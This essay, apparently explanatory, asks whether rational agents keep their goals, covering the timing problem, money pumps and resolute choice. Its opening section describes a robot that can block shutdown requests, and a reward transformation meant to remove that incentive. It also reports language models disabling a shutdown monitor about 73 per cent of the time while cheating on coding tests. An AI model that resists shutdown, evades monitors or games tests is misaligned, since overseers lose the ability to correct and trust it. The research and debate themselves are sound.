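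In Hudson's example, a robot has to reach a target. On the direct route it crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request. It can also make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 1, and a request arrives half the time if the robot hasn't pressed the button.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the transformed goal |
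|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.5 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.5 |

The transformation starts by letting the robot refuse requests at no cost, so that it has no reason to pay for the detour. It then gives the robot a new goal that concerns only the reward for its current choice. That reward is the long-run value that the original goal would assign to the same act if the robot refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them:

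R(a, accept) = Q(a, refuse) + δ.

Here *a* is the rest of the action, Q is its expected value under the original goal, and δ is the bonus (0.5 in the table). The robot goes straight to the target and accepts any request. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept a request, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

Like the violinist who cares only about playing well tonight, the transformed robot doesn't mind what it will value tomorrow. It still acts with foresight, because its immediate reward is based on a forecast. So an agent can pursue a long project competently with no instrumental reason to preserve its goal.

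A robot with the original goal wouldn't normally choose the transformation, however, because under that goal, going directly and accepting requests is worth 5 and refusing them is worth 10. It would adopt the new goal only if it gained something else, such as people's cooperation, which Hudson thinks corrigible agents are more likely to get. Otherwise its designers would have to install the new goal. Hudson's proof also covers only agents that don't value keeping their goals for its own sake. Someone who cared about remaining a pacifist, as well as about peace, would still have a reason to resist the change.

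Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code that could pass its tests only by cheating, and Hudson told them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When Hudson gave them the ordinary goal of passing and told them they could disable the monitor, they did so about 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 per cent of the time, although they cheated about as often. This is weak evidence about agents that really have such a goal, since the models may just have been following instructions that favoured accepting shutdown.

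### Are these agents loyal to their old values?

Defenders of the preservation argument can reply that an agent that changes its values for reasons like these hasn't betrayed its old ones. The clip maker joined the alliance because it would get more clips. Similarly, a founder who resigns because her charity will do more good under someone else hasn't abandoned its cause. On this view, a rational agent always chooses by its present values, and sometimes the best way to serve those values is to change them.

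This seems right about how these agents choose, and it isn't true by definition. It still counts against the hedonistic clip maker, which let production collapse. But it supports only current-value evaluation. To predict that a rational agent's goals will stay the same, we would need the further claim that it keeps its present values.

The reply also depends on treating an agent's values as a single ranking. The trader's desire to be compassionate gave him a reason to care less about money, and it outweighed his love of money, which gave him no such reason. He was therefore loyal to his values taken together but not to each of them.

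An agent loses nothing by keeping its values if four conditions hold, as they do in Everitt and colleagues' model: others can't respond to its values, it doesn't care which values it has, it can combine any act with any utility function, and storing a utility function takes no resources. The tack maker, the trader, the two buttons and the platinum clause each break one of these conditions. People rarely meet all four, if only because their friends, employers and enemies constantly judge what they care about and act accordingly. Miller and colleagues expect an agent far more powerful than everyone around it to have little reason to change its values, because it needn't worry about how others treat it.

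An agent that changes its values may also later act against its original ones. Miller and colleagues imagine that the allied clip and tack makers meet a powerful third machine that loves tacks and hates clips. It threatens war unless both adopt its goal. Suppose a war would leave them with 20 clips and 20 tacks, while giving in would produce 100 tacks and no clips. By their shared goal, war is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 and giving in is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 100 = 50, so they give in. The original clip maker would have preferred war, since 20 clips are better than none. Its successor now wants to get rid of clips, even though each change was the best choice by the values the machine held at the time.

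The clip maker could have protected itself by including in the shared goal a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original standard. But it changed its goal to win its partners' trust, and Miller and colleagues point out that partners will trust a machine less if its old goal has made the new one easier to abandon.

Competition could push this much further. Miller and colleagues describe a world in which many agents compete for scarce resources and any agent slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies. An agent gets more resources by giving more weight to whatever makes others treat it well. Unless the agents can all agree on a limit, each survivor ends up giving almost no weight to what it originally wanted. A clip maker in that world may be right to accept every reduction in the weight it gives to clips, because if it refused one it would die and make no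 more clips.

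## Is it irrational to give up a goal you still have?

A clip maker that cares less about clips in order to survive is still acting for the sake of clips. Suppose instead that a clip maker gives up its goal when nobody has threatened it or offered it a bargain, keeping the goal would take no resources, and it knows that far fewer clips will exist as a result. If the preservation argument is right, this machine has made a mistake. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that the machine has broken no rule about taking means to ends. "Instrumental convergence" is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental goals, such as keeping the final goals they have.

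### Rationality about means and about ends

*Means-rationality* is taking suitable means to one's ends. *Ends-rationality* is choosing or revising those ends in response to reasons. A man who spends his life very skillfully collecting used bus tickets is means-rational, and any mistake he is making is about what to want.

If agents are ends-rational, a rational agent might change its final values. The collector could come to see that the tickets aren't worth having, and stop collecting them. Southan and colleagues set this possibility aside because the writers they criticise can't rely on ends-rationality. Bostrom pairs the preservation argument with the *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If greater intelligence made agents respond to reasons for having one end and not another, some combinations of great intelligence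 and foolish goals would presumably be impossible. So someone who accepts both claims has to show that even an agent with no view about which ends are worth having would be wrong to drop the one it has.

This restriction makes the Gandhi example less appealing. Southan points out that believing killing is wrong may by itself give an agent a reason not to become a killer. An argument meant to apply to every possible agent can't depend on the agent having such a belief. A fairer test would use a goal that nobody has a moral reason to keep.

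### Does a rule about means forbid dropping the end?

Philosophers disagree about what means-rationality requires. Suppose that a traveller intends to catch a train at six in the morning and believes that she will catch it only if she sets an alarm. She has no intention of setting one. Something is wrong with this combination, but we can state the rule she breaks in two ways:

- *Narrow scope*: if you intend an end and believe that a means is necessary for it, then rationality requires you to intend the means.
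- *Wide scope*: rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe that a means is necessary for it, you intend the means.

The wording is nearly the same, but in the wide-scope version the requirement covers the whole conditional. It rules out a combination of attitudes but leaves open which one to change. The traveller can comply by deciding to set the alarm or by giving up the trip. In the narrow-scope version, she can comply only by deciding to set the alarm. If she gives up the trip, the requirement no longer applies to her, but she hasn't met it.

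The philosopher John Broome defended the wide-scope reading, which avoids an awkward result about bad ends. Joseph Raz argues in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that a murderer can't give himself a reason to poison his victim merely by making it his goal to kill him. If the narrow-scope rule supplied reasons, he could. The wide-scope rule requires only that he be consistent, which he can do by giving up the goal and letting the victim live.

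The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* uses a related example to distinguish being coherent from having a reason. A madman wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button is the only way to do it. On a theory that bases reasons on what is valuable independently of anyone's desires, he has no reason to press the button, but one could still call him coherent for intending to. If he woke up tomorrow with no wish for war, he would be no less coherent than before, and on that theory he would be more in line with his reasons.

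Neither version of the rule requires the traveller to keep intending to catch the train. On the wide-scope version, giving up the trip is one way to comply, and on the narrow-scope version, giving it up ends the requirement. So a rule connecting means to ends doesn't obviously include a rule against dropping ends, and anyone who thinks it does needs to argue for that.

### Marian and the button

A critic of Southan and colleagues simplified one of their examples into a useful test case. Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal and never finish the wall. She knows all this. She spends the first day painting, doesn't press the button, and on the second day leaves the wall half done.

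On the first day Marian has the goal of a blue wall, and she does the painting required that day. On the second day she does nothing towards a blue wall, but she no longer has that goal. Southan and colleagues conclude that she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time. They call this the *timing problem* for the claim that means-rationality requires agents to preserve their goals.

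Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is therefore usually rational. They claim only that an agent who drops a goal has not been means-irrational, and they don't predict that agents will do this. Their claim still goes further than Gallow's, because Gallow's imaginary agent Sia makes no mistake when her desires favour a change, while Southan and colleagues would excuse her for changing even when her desires favour staying the same.

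The timing problem would defeat the preservation argument if we wanted it to show that anyone who drops a goal is irrational, but it would do much less damage if we wanted to predict what agents will do. A machine that nearly always does what is useful for its goal will nearly always keep that goal, whether or not dropping it would be irrational.

The reasoning also depends on the claim that someone who is never irrational at any particular moment isn't irrational at all, which not everyone accepts. Andreou (2023), for instance, discusses Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. But critics of the timing problem don't need this idea if they can find a moment at which Marian is irrational.

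### The delay objection

The obvious candidate for a mistake is her not pressing the button on the first day. She has the goal then, and she can see that the wall won't get finished unless she presses it. Southan and colleagues call this argument the *delay objection* because it treats the failure on the second day as the delayed result of a mistake on the first.

Southan and colleagues agree that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself of the means to an end. If Marian threw away her only brush on the first night while still intending to paint the next day, she would be means-irrational. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. Marian would wake up without the brush still wanting a blue wall and unable to paint it, whereas if she had given up the goal, she would wake up wanting something else. Because an agent that loses a goal in this way never fails at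 a goal it still has, they infer that it hasn't violated means-rationality.

The critic who devised the example replies that they have misidentified means-irrationality, which is failing to take the necessary means to a goal rather than failing to achieve it. A careful painter isn't irrational just because a storm ruins her wall, and a careless painter is still irrational if her neighbour finishes the job for her. Marian's goal is to paint the wall, and keeping that goal is a necessary means to achieving it. She therefore goes wrong when she decides not to press, whatever she wants on the second day.

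Southan and colleagues' exception is justified only if an agent can succeed or fail only at goals it has at the time. Suppose a mother wants her children to have money after her death. While still wanting this, she cancels her life insurance on a whim and makes no other provision. Her children end up poor after she dies, when she no longer has any goals, so she never fails at a goal she has at the time. Yet she clearly neglected the means to her goal. Southan and colleagues could answer that their exception doesn't cover her, since she gave up a policy and not a goal. But then the timing of the failure can't justify the exception, and they need another ground for it.

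### Changing one's mind and letting a goal lapse

The critic's reply works best when some time passes between the decision and the loss of the goal. Marian decides on the first day and loses her goal later. In between, she intends to paint the wall and believes she must press the button to finish, but she doesn't intend to press it. The wide-scope rule forbids this combination, so Marian is irrational under it, even though it lets people drop their goals freely.

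Suppose instead that there is no button, and at noon on the first day Marian decides that the wall can stay as it is. In deciding this, she stops intending to paint it, so she never has the forbidden combination of attitudes. Even if her goal counted against dropping it until noon, the wide-scope rule governs only which attitudes a person may have together, and not how she may move from one set to another. To call her irrational, we would need a further rule, perhaps that nobody may revise an end without a reason. That would be a rule of ends-rationality, and both sides have agreed to leave such rules out.

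The timing argument therefore seems to work for changes of mind, but not for pressing a button that changes your goals. The preservation argument is mostly about cases like the button. Gandhi would be taking the pill while he still opposed murder, and a machine that rewrites its code uses its old goal to choose the new code.

Even so, means-rationality rarely requires anyone to take steps to keep a goal. Broome's fuller statement of the rule, in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), applies only if the agent believes that the means won't come about unless she intends it. A novelist may know that she will finish her book next year only if she still wants to. She can rationally have no intention of keeping that desire, because she expects it to last without her help. Marian would be in the same position if her goal normally lasted overnight.

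It might also matter whether Marian has started painting. In *Rational Powers in Action*, Tenenbaum argues that the requirement arises from intentional action, so it wouldn't yet apply to Marian if she had only made plans. The philosopher John Brunero objects that someone can be instrumentally irrational about an intention before doing anything to carry it out. That seems right. If the traveller goes to bed without setting an alarm, she has gone wrong even though she hasn't begun her journey.

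A rule about necessary means is also limited because keeping a goal is often useful without being necessary. If a neighbour might finish the wall, Marian could lose her goal and still get a blue wall, so the rule no longer requires her to press the button, even though pressing it would make a blue wall more likely. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what promoting a goal is. If it means raising the probability of achieving the goal, then pressing the button promotes Marian's goal whatever the neighbour does. But we would then need a principle requiring agents to promote their goals as well as they can, which is closer to maximising expected utility than to either version of Broome's rule.

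### The goal-first objection

Southan and colleagues also consider a *goal-first objection*, which puts the goal ahead of the agent who has it. Marian's goal was a blue wall. She has stopped caring about it, but the wall still isn't blue.

Their answer is that Marian fails by the standard of that goal, but never by the standard of a goal she has. This is persuasive about the second day. A clip maker isn't irrational for ignoring someone else's goal of making more thumbtacks, and once Marian has lost her own goal, it is much like someone else's. Southan gives a simpler example, in which Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever she is offered it. She abandons the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. An objector would count her refusal as a failure, but Southan does not.

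Ronya seems blameless partly because people who want cake tomorrow generally want it on the assumption that they will still feel like it. Parfit described such desires as conditional on their own persistence. Other desires lack this condition. The mother wants her children to have money whether or not she is there to want it, and someone who wants a forest to survive usually wants that even if they stop caring about forests. If Marian's goal is like theirs, then on the first day it already concerns the colour of the wall on the second, even if she no longer cares by then. Southan acknowledges that cake isn't the best example.

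### Whose values count tomorrow?

In online discussion of the paper, one participant traced the disagreement to how an agent adds up value over time. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of the world on successive days, V₀ the agent's values when it decides, and V₁, V₂ and so on its values on each later day. An agent might maximise the expected value of

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + V₀(s₃) + …

or of

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + V₃(s₃) + …

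An agent can evaluate outcomes by its current values or by the values it will have in the future. Everitt and colleagues compared the two, and only the first gives the agent a reason to protect its values. One critic concluded that Southan and colleagues must mean the second, since they see no fault in an agent failing at a goal it no longer has.

Southan rejects this reading. On Southan's view, abandoning a goal doesn't frustrate anything, but it needn't satisfy anything either. To see how these positions differ, suppose that if Marian presses the button, she has a 90 per cent chance of finishing the wall, because it might rain. If she doesn't press it, she will want only to rest on the second day, and she is sure to manage that. We can ignore the first day, which is the same either way.

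| What we count on the second day | If she presses | If she doesn't press | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success by her first-day values | 0.9 | 0 | Pressing |
| Success by her second-day values | 0.9 | 1 | Not pressing |
| Expected failures at goals she has at the time | 0.1 | 0 | Not pressing |
| Means neglected to goals she has at the time | 0 | 0 | Neither |

Southan and colleagues need the bottom row. They have to treat means-rationality as a set of prohibitions that Marian either breaks or doesn't, rather than a quantity for her to maximise or minimise. The third row looks similar, but an agent that tried to minimise its failures would have a reason to drop any goal at which it might fail, which goes far beyond their modest conclusion.

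That view of means-rationality is coherent, but it doesn't tell Marian whether to press on the first day, because it permits both options. If she consults her goal, it favours pressing. Southan suggests that an agent could consult its present goal and still regard the failure of that goal as irrelevant in any future where it no longer has it. But if Marian has a utility function, she must assign that future a value. Suppose that a blue wall is worth 1 to her, an unfinished wall that she still wants to finish is worth 0, and an unfinished wall that she no longer cares about is worth *x*. Pressing is worth 0.9 and not pressing is worth *x*, so she should press if *x* is below 0.9 and refrain if it is above, and she is indifferent only if it is exactly 0.9. For both options to be permissible in general, she would have to be unable to compare the two futures, and then she wouldn't have a utility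 function of the standard kind.

Another participant thought that the timing problem arises only for short-sighted agents. A machine that cares only about the next ten paperclips won't mind if making them also gives it a taste for cakes. Southan replied that short-sightedness is irrelevant to the argument, and Marian's case supports this. She can buy paint today to use tomorrow, so she is short-sighted only about her own motives.

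### Is a goal an intention or a desire?

Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. People revise their intentions all the time. Someone who intends to go to the cinema but decides at the last minute to stay at home needn't be acting irrationally. Researchers who program software agents treat an agent's commitment to its goals as separate from the goals themselves. A blindly committed agent pursues a goal until it succeeds. A single-minded agent also gives up a goal when it has failed, and an open-minded one can drop a goal on purpose. All three have goals, so having a goal, at least in this sense of the word, doesn't require persisting in it.

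Many critics have a different notion of a goal. One argued that a goal without a desire is hardly a goal. For example, an employee who tells her boss that her goal is to finish a report, but doesn't care whether it gets finished, isn't being entirely honest. If having a goal includes wanting the outcome, then an agent that foresees losing the outcome has a reason against the change. Southan agreed that a challenge to the argument should focus on what it means to have a goal.

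Other writers define goals in ways that make them harder to give up. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* discusses the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who initially treats "goal" and "utility function" as interchangeable. If having a goal means doing nothing but maximising a utility function, the clip maker that knowingly gives up clips for nothing never had clips as its goal. In *The Life-Goals Framework*, an essay on moral reasoning, an objective becomes a life goal only when a person decides that it is worth orienting their life around and no longer sees it as a means to satisfying their needs. People do sometimes change their life goals, but by the standard of the earlier goal, any such change is a failure to preserve it. That doesn't settle whether the change is irrational, since a woman who leaves a cult also fails by the cult's standard.

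The two sides disagree about rationality, not just about the word "goal". If both take goals to be intentions, they should agree that the Marian who changes her mind at noon hasn't broken the wide-scope rule. But they still disagree about the Marian with the button. Southan and colleagues deny that she must take steps to keep an intention she still has, while their critic thinks that such steps are means like any other. The critic seems to have the stronger case.

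If having a goal means wanting an outcome, whether or not you will still want it when it arrives, the case against Marian is stronger. She wants the wall to be blue, pressing the button has no downside for her, and she knows the wall won't be blue unless she does. By standard decision theory, pressing is the better choice. Southan and colleagues could reply that they were discussing means-rationality, not expected utility, but then their argument wouldn't address the version of the preservation argument that Everitt and colleagues proved.

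Southan doubts that having a final goal ever requires protecting it. If someone claimed that Ally, an altruist, and Egon, an egoist, ought to protect their goals, Southan would want an explanation. There is one for Ally, at least. She wants people's interests served next year as well as this year, and she can foresee that they will be served less well if she stops caring. This explanation would fail if she wanted to help people only for as long as she felt like it, but it doesn't depend on altruism. It also applies to a machine whose goal is to destroy buildings, because the machine can foresee that fewer of the remaining buildings will be destroyed if it loses that goal.

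Southan and colleagues object that Bostrom and Omohundro wanted a conclusion about nearly any intelligent agent, however alien, and that Ally's kind of goal is an extra assumption. They are right that it is an extra assumption, though Bostrom's version already assumed a final goal that extends into the future. His critics can fairly ask how many agents want outcomes unconditionally, as Ally does. In the online discussion, the participant who wrote down the two sums thought that people roughly do, and Southan found it plausible that artificial agents might too. Neither thought this followed from means-rationality.

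## Does an agent whose values change end up worse off?

Marian got what she wanted on the second day, so by the values she had then, losing her goal didn't harm her. But some agents whose values change do worse by every standard they ever hold, which is a second argument for keeping one's values stable.

Suppose an agent has a voucher that will pay for a day's food at an animal shelter on Saturday, and a dealer has one that will pay for a day's teaching at a school. On Monday the agent cares more about teaching, so it pays the dealer $1 to swap vouchers. On Tuesday it cares more about animals, so it pays another $1 to swap back. It now has its original voucher but is $2 poorer. By both its Monday and its Tuesday values, it would have done better to refuse both trades. Philosophers call this a *money pump* because the dealer could keep charging the agent for as long as its preference kept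 reversing.

### What produces the loss

The reversal has to be strong enough to outweigh the fee. Suppose the agent values A at 10 and B at 6 on Monday, in the same units as the money, and A at 6 and B at 10 on Tuesday. Each swap is worth 4 to the agent when it makes it, so the dealer could have charged almost 4 each time. If the values had differed by less than the fee of 1, the agent wouldn't have traded.

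The example also depends on the vouchers doing nothing until Saturday. If they took effect daily, the agent would have bought a day's teaching while it cared about teaching. Similarly, a family that pays to exchange its skis for a boat every spring, and the boat for skis every autumn, isn't wasting money, because it uses both.

An agent that changes its values only once can lose money only once on each thing it owns, by selling it and then buying it back for more. It could lose money forever only if its values kept changing back and forth, or if its preferences were circular. Omohundro gives an example of circular preferences in which a driver pays for every lap between Memphis, New York and Chicago, though the driver's values never change.

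The dealer also needs some power over the price. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv 2007) shows that in a competitive market no consumer trades her way to a sure loss, even if she is wrong about how she will behave later, though a monopolist could exploit her. In our example, rival dealers would undercut one another until the fee just covered the cost of a swap. If swapping cost them nothing, the agent would end up with B and all its money. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson 2004) adds that when trading has costs, such losses are plausible only if people mispredict their own behaviour.

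Preferences can reverse just because time passes, without anything like a conversion. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who plans her spending and gives less weight to pleasures the further off they are. Suppose she gives full weight to today's pleasures and half weight to all later ones. She can have either a treat worth 10 on Friday or one worth 15 on Saturday. On Thursday the treats count for 5 and 7.5, so she chooses Saturday's. On Friday they count for 10 and 7.5, so she switches to Friday's. A dealer could charge her for both decisions.

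Strotz proved that such a person will stick to her plans only if she discounts at a constant rate, so that each extra day multiplies the weight by the same factor. If the factor is 0.8, Saturday's treat counts for 9.6 on Thursday and the earlier treat counts for 8. On Friday they count for 12 and 10, so she prefers Saturday's treat on both days. The agent in Everitt and colleagues' model also discounts at a constant rate, so its preferences don't reverse just because time passes.

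### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

An agent can respond to a coming change of values in several ways. A *naive* agent ignores the change, follows the plan that is best by its present values, and makes a new plan once those values have changed. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will choose later and does whatever is best now given that prediction. A *resolute* agent adopts the plan that is best by its present values and sticks to it even after those values have changed.

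The economist Peter Hammond (1976) gave the example of a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop, and would rather never try it than become addicted. But once he has tried it, he will prefer to carry on. If he is naive, he tries it, expecting to stop, and becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, he reasons backwards from the later choice, sees that he wouldn't stop, and never tries it. The philosopher Edward McClennen (1990) defended the resolute response, which is to try the drug and then stop as planned.

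Sophisticated agents may also be able to restrict their later choices. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and get home alive, but he knows that their song will make him want to steer towards them. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. If he couldn't be tied up, a sophisticated Ulysses would have to avoid the Sirens and miss the song, while a resolute Ulysses would listen and stick to his plan to sail on.

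Strotz calls this strategy precommitment and gives more ordinary examples. He chose to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner, and he thought people joined Christmas savings clubs with poor returns for similar reasons.

Now suppose the dealer will write the agent's name on voucher A for an extra 2, after which nobody can exchange it. The table shows the value of the agent's final voucher minus what the agent has paid.

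| Agent | What it does | By Monday's values | By Tuesday's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys A, then buys B back | 6 − 2 = 4 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Sophisticated, unable to bind itself | Keeps B | 6 | 10 |
| Sophisticated, able to bind itself | Buys A with its name on it | 10 − 3 = 7 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Resolute | Buys A and keeps it | 10 − 1 = 9 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

Keeping B is better than the naive agent's result by both sets of values, so foresight is enough to prevent the sure loss. But if the agent wants A on Monday, it has to pay to bind itself. It would pay up to 3, the price at which it does no better than by keeping B. It would pay the same to stop its values from changing, which would also ensure that it kept A. But the resolute agent does better by both sets of values than the one that binds itself, because it keeps the same voucher without paying the extra 2.

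This makes resolute choice attractive, but on Tuesday the resolute agent has to keep A even though it could pay 1 for something it values 4 more. McClennen and Gauthier reply that rational agents should follow whichever way of deliberating serves their concerns best, even if it sometimes requires an action that doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) tests this reply with a puzzle from Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you would be paid before it was time to drink it. McClennen and Gauthier say that you should form the intention and then drink, but others find it absurd to make yourself ill for nothing.

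Resolute choice is easier to defend when the change in preferences is temporary. Ulysses will be glad he kept to his course once he can no longer hear the Sirens. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, a planner should, other things being equal, avoid departing from a plan in ways she will later regret. This gives a woman who wants to save for retirement, but prefers one more small luxury whenever she gets paid, a reason to stick to her plan. But if the agent with the vouchers goes on caring more about animals, it will never regret buying B back, although it may regret having bought A. So Bratman's condition gives it no reason to keep A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mostly discusses agents whose choices serve some lasting concern badly, and it allows that inconsistency may be inevitable for anyone who has changed too much to have such a concern.

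### When foresight doesn't help

Foresight protected the agent with the vouchers because refusing the first trade also prevented the second. It doesn't help in a case that *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) adapts from Parfit. A Russian nobleman of 20 is fervently left-wing but knows that by middle age he will be just as fervently right-wing. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes whether or not he signed. If he makes both gifts, their effects will cancel out.

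Suppose each $50,000 he keeps is worth 1 to him, a gift to the side he supports is worth 2, and a gift to the other side is worth −2.

| What he does | By his values at 20 | By his values at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to neither side | 2 | 2 |
| Gives only to the left | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Gives only to the right | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Gives to both sides | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Signing makes him better off by 1 at 20, and giving to the right makes him better off by 1 at 60, whatever he does at the other age. So he gives to both sides, even though at both ages he would have preferred to keep the money. Predicting at 20 that he will give to the right only gives him a reason to offset that gift. His situation is a prisoner's dilemma between himself at 20 and himself at 60. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but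 both end up worse off than if neither had done so.

But not every change in preferences makes such losses possible. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) describes consumers whose tastes change but who spend their money the same way whether they are naive or sophisticated. In one such case, how a consumer will later divide up her remaining money doesn't affect what she spends today, so she gains nothing by predicting it. She buys the same things as someone whose preferences never change, and nobody can impoverish her through a series of market trades.

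### Does a loss over time prove irrationality?

Hedden uses the term *diachronic tragedy* for cases like the nobleman's, in which people's preferences lead them to perform one series of acts even though, at every stage, they would prefer another series they could have performed. Philosophers often infer that the preferences are irrational. Hedden thinks this inference needs an argument, because attitudes can have bad results without being irrational. For example, it isn't irrational to have an accurate opinion of one's talents, even though an inflated one may make one happier and more successful.

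The best argument Hedden can find for calling such preferences irrational is that they leave people no way to avoid doing something they ought not to do. Given his preferences, the nobleman ought to sign at 20 and ought to give at 60, but ought not to do both, and he can't satisfy all three requirements.

Hedden rejects the requirement not to do both. He argues that rationality can only require people to choose among their options, and that their options at any moment are the decisions they can make at that moment. Suppose a hiker comes to a swollen creek that she could cross, but she seriously doubts that she can. It would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another way over. So an option has to be something she can do and believes is completely under her control, and whether it is an option has to depend only on her present beliefs and desires. Hedden argues that only present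 decisions meet these conditions.

On this view, a forty-year sequence of acts is never an option, although a decision to carry it out may be. If the nobleman believes at 20 that a decision now can settle what he does later, he ought to decide to give only to the left, and he is irrational if he just signs and leaves the rest for later. If he doesn't believe this, he can sign at 20 and give at 60 without making an irrational decision.

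This applies *time-slice rationality*, the view that rational requirements apply only to an agent at a single moment. If that view is right, someone who is never irrational at any moment isn't irrational at all, which is a premise the timing problem relied on. Hedden compares the nobleman to the two parties in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, since nobody thinks they together form one irrational person. Strotz had already made a similar comparison, writing that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals".

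Circular preferences can also lose an agent money in this way, and Hedden thinks a good case can be made that they are irrational, because there can't be more reason to want Memphis than New York, New York than Chicago, and Chicago than Memphis. But that would be a fault in the agent's preferences at a single moment, whether or not anyone exploited it.

Bratman thinks rational requirements also apply across time. People can pursue complicated projects only because they make plans and mostly keep to them, so he argues there is rational pressure to stick to a plan unless there is a problem with it. Broome's example of Abraham shows why someone might want such a requirement. God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose neither obeying nor refusing is better, and they aren't equally good either. Abraham may then reasonably set out, and he may reasonably turn back at the mountain. But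 he would have done better to stay home, because he has now damaged his son's trust for nothing.

Abraham does seem to have made a mistake, and Bratman can explain it: Abraham dropped a plan even though no new problem with it had arisen. Hedden could reply that Abraham still has the intention when he reaches the mountain, so the fault may lie in how his attitudes fit together at that moment. Hedden also mentions the possibility that people who fall into diachronic tragedy have perfectly good preferences but lack an ability that rationality requires, namely to settle what they will do later by deciding now.

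Even if Bratman is right, his requirement concerns plans rather than values, and it applies only while there is no problem with the plan. A man who has become right-wing will see an obvious problem with a plan to fund the left. Bratman has since suggested that when rationality requires people to stick to a plan against their current preferences, there may also be rational pressure to change those preferences. That is closer to a requirement to keep one's values, but it too applies only while there is no problem with the plan.

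The exploitation argument also gives no reason to favor an agent's current values over its later ones. The nobleman could avoid his loss by staying left-wing, but he could avoid it equally well by becoming right-wing at 20. The conflict between his values at the two ages exposes him to the loss, and either choice would remove that conflict.

### Should an agent defer to its later self?

In the case of beliefs, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1984) argued that the earlier self should give way. His principle of *Reflection* states that

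P₀(H | P₁(H) = r) = r,

where P₀(H) is the probability you now give to a claim H, and P₁(H) is the probability you will give it later. If you are certain that tomorrow you will think rain on Sunday is 70 per cent likely, you should think so today.

Van Fraassen defends the principle with a betting argument that works like the money pump. Suppose you think today that rain is 30 per cent likely, but you are certain that tomorrow you will think it 70 per cent likely. Today you would accept 0.30 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. Tomorrow you would pay 0.70 for an identical ticket. The tickets cancel out, so you lose 0.40 whether or not it rains.

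Ordinary learning doesn't lead to a sure loss of this kind. Suppose a woman thinks rain is 30 per cent likely and is about to read a forecast. The forecast is equally likely to raise her estimate to 50 per cent or lower it to 10 per cent. Her expected later estimate is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as her current one. She knows her estimate will change but not in which direction, so a dealer who knows no more than she does can't be sure of making money from her. She may still lose money, like someone who buys a house and sells it at a loss after finding damp, but neither has been irrational.

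Hedden notes that Reflection is widely thought to have many counterexamples. In one from David Christensen (1991), a person is about to take a drug that will make him confident that he can fly. He shouldn't believe it now just because he will believe it later, even if a bookmaker could profit from the difference. The principle is more plausible if it covers only later beliefs that you expect to reach by gathering evidence and reasoning well, without forgetting anything. Your later self will then know everything you know now and more, so it will be better able to answer the same question.

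The counterpart for values would require an agent to value each outcome now as it expects to value it later. The nobleman would have to support the political right at 20. If Gandhi were certain that someone would secretly give him the murder pill, he would have to approve of murder already.

Restricting this principle to later values that are better informed doesn't help much. The nobleman will know more at 60, and may have learned that the policies he supported at 20 made the poor poorer. If he wanted at 20 to help the poor, he has good reason to defer to his older self about which policies do so. But this is a reason to defer only about beliefs. At 60 he might agree with his younger self about what every policy would do, but care more about tradition and less about the poor. Age or the company of other landowners might have caused this change, and neither gives his younger self a reason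 to think the new values are better.

Later beliefs about the weather can be more accurate because there is a fact about whether it will rain. Values can be more accurate in this sense only if some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants. If so, the nobleman might have reason at 20 to defer to his later values, provided he had evidence that they were better, but he might equally have reason at 60 to defer to the values he had at 20.

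## Can there be a good reason to adopt new final values?

Southan and colleagues argued only about means, so they left open whether the man who collects used bus tickets could have a good reason to stop. If he could, reasons apply to ends as well as means, and an agent might have a good reason to give up a final value or adopt a new one. Adopting a new one is harder to explain, because the agent doesn't yet care about the thing it would have a reason to value.

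### Reasons that start from what you already care about

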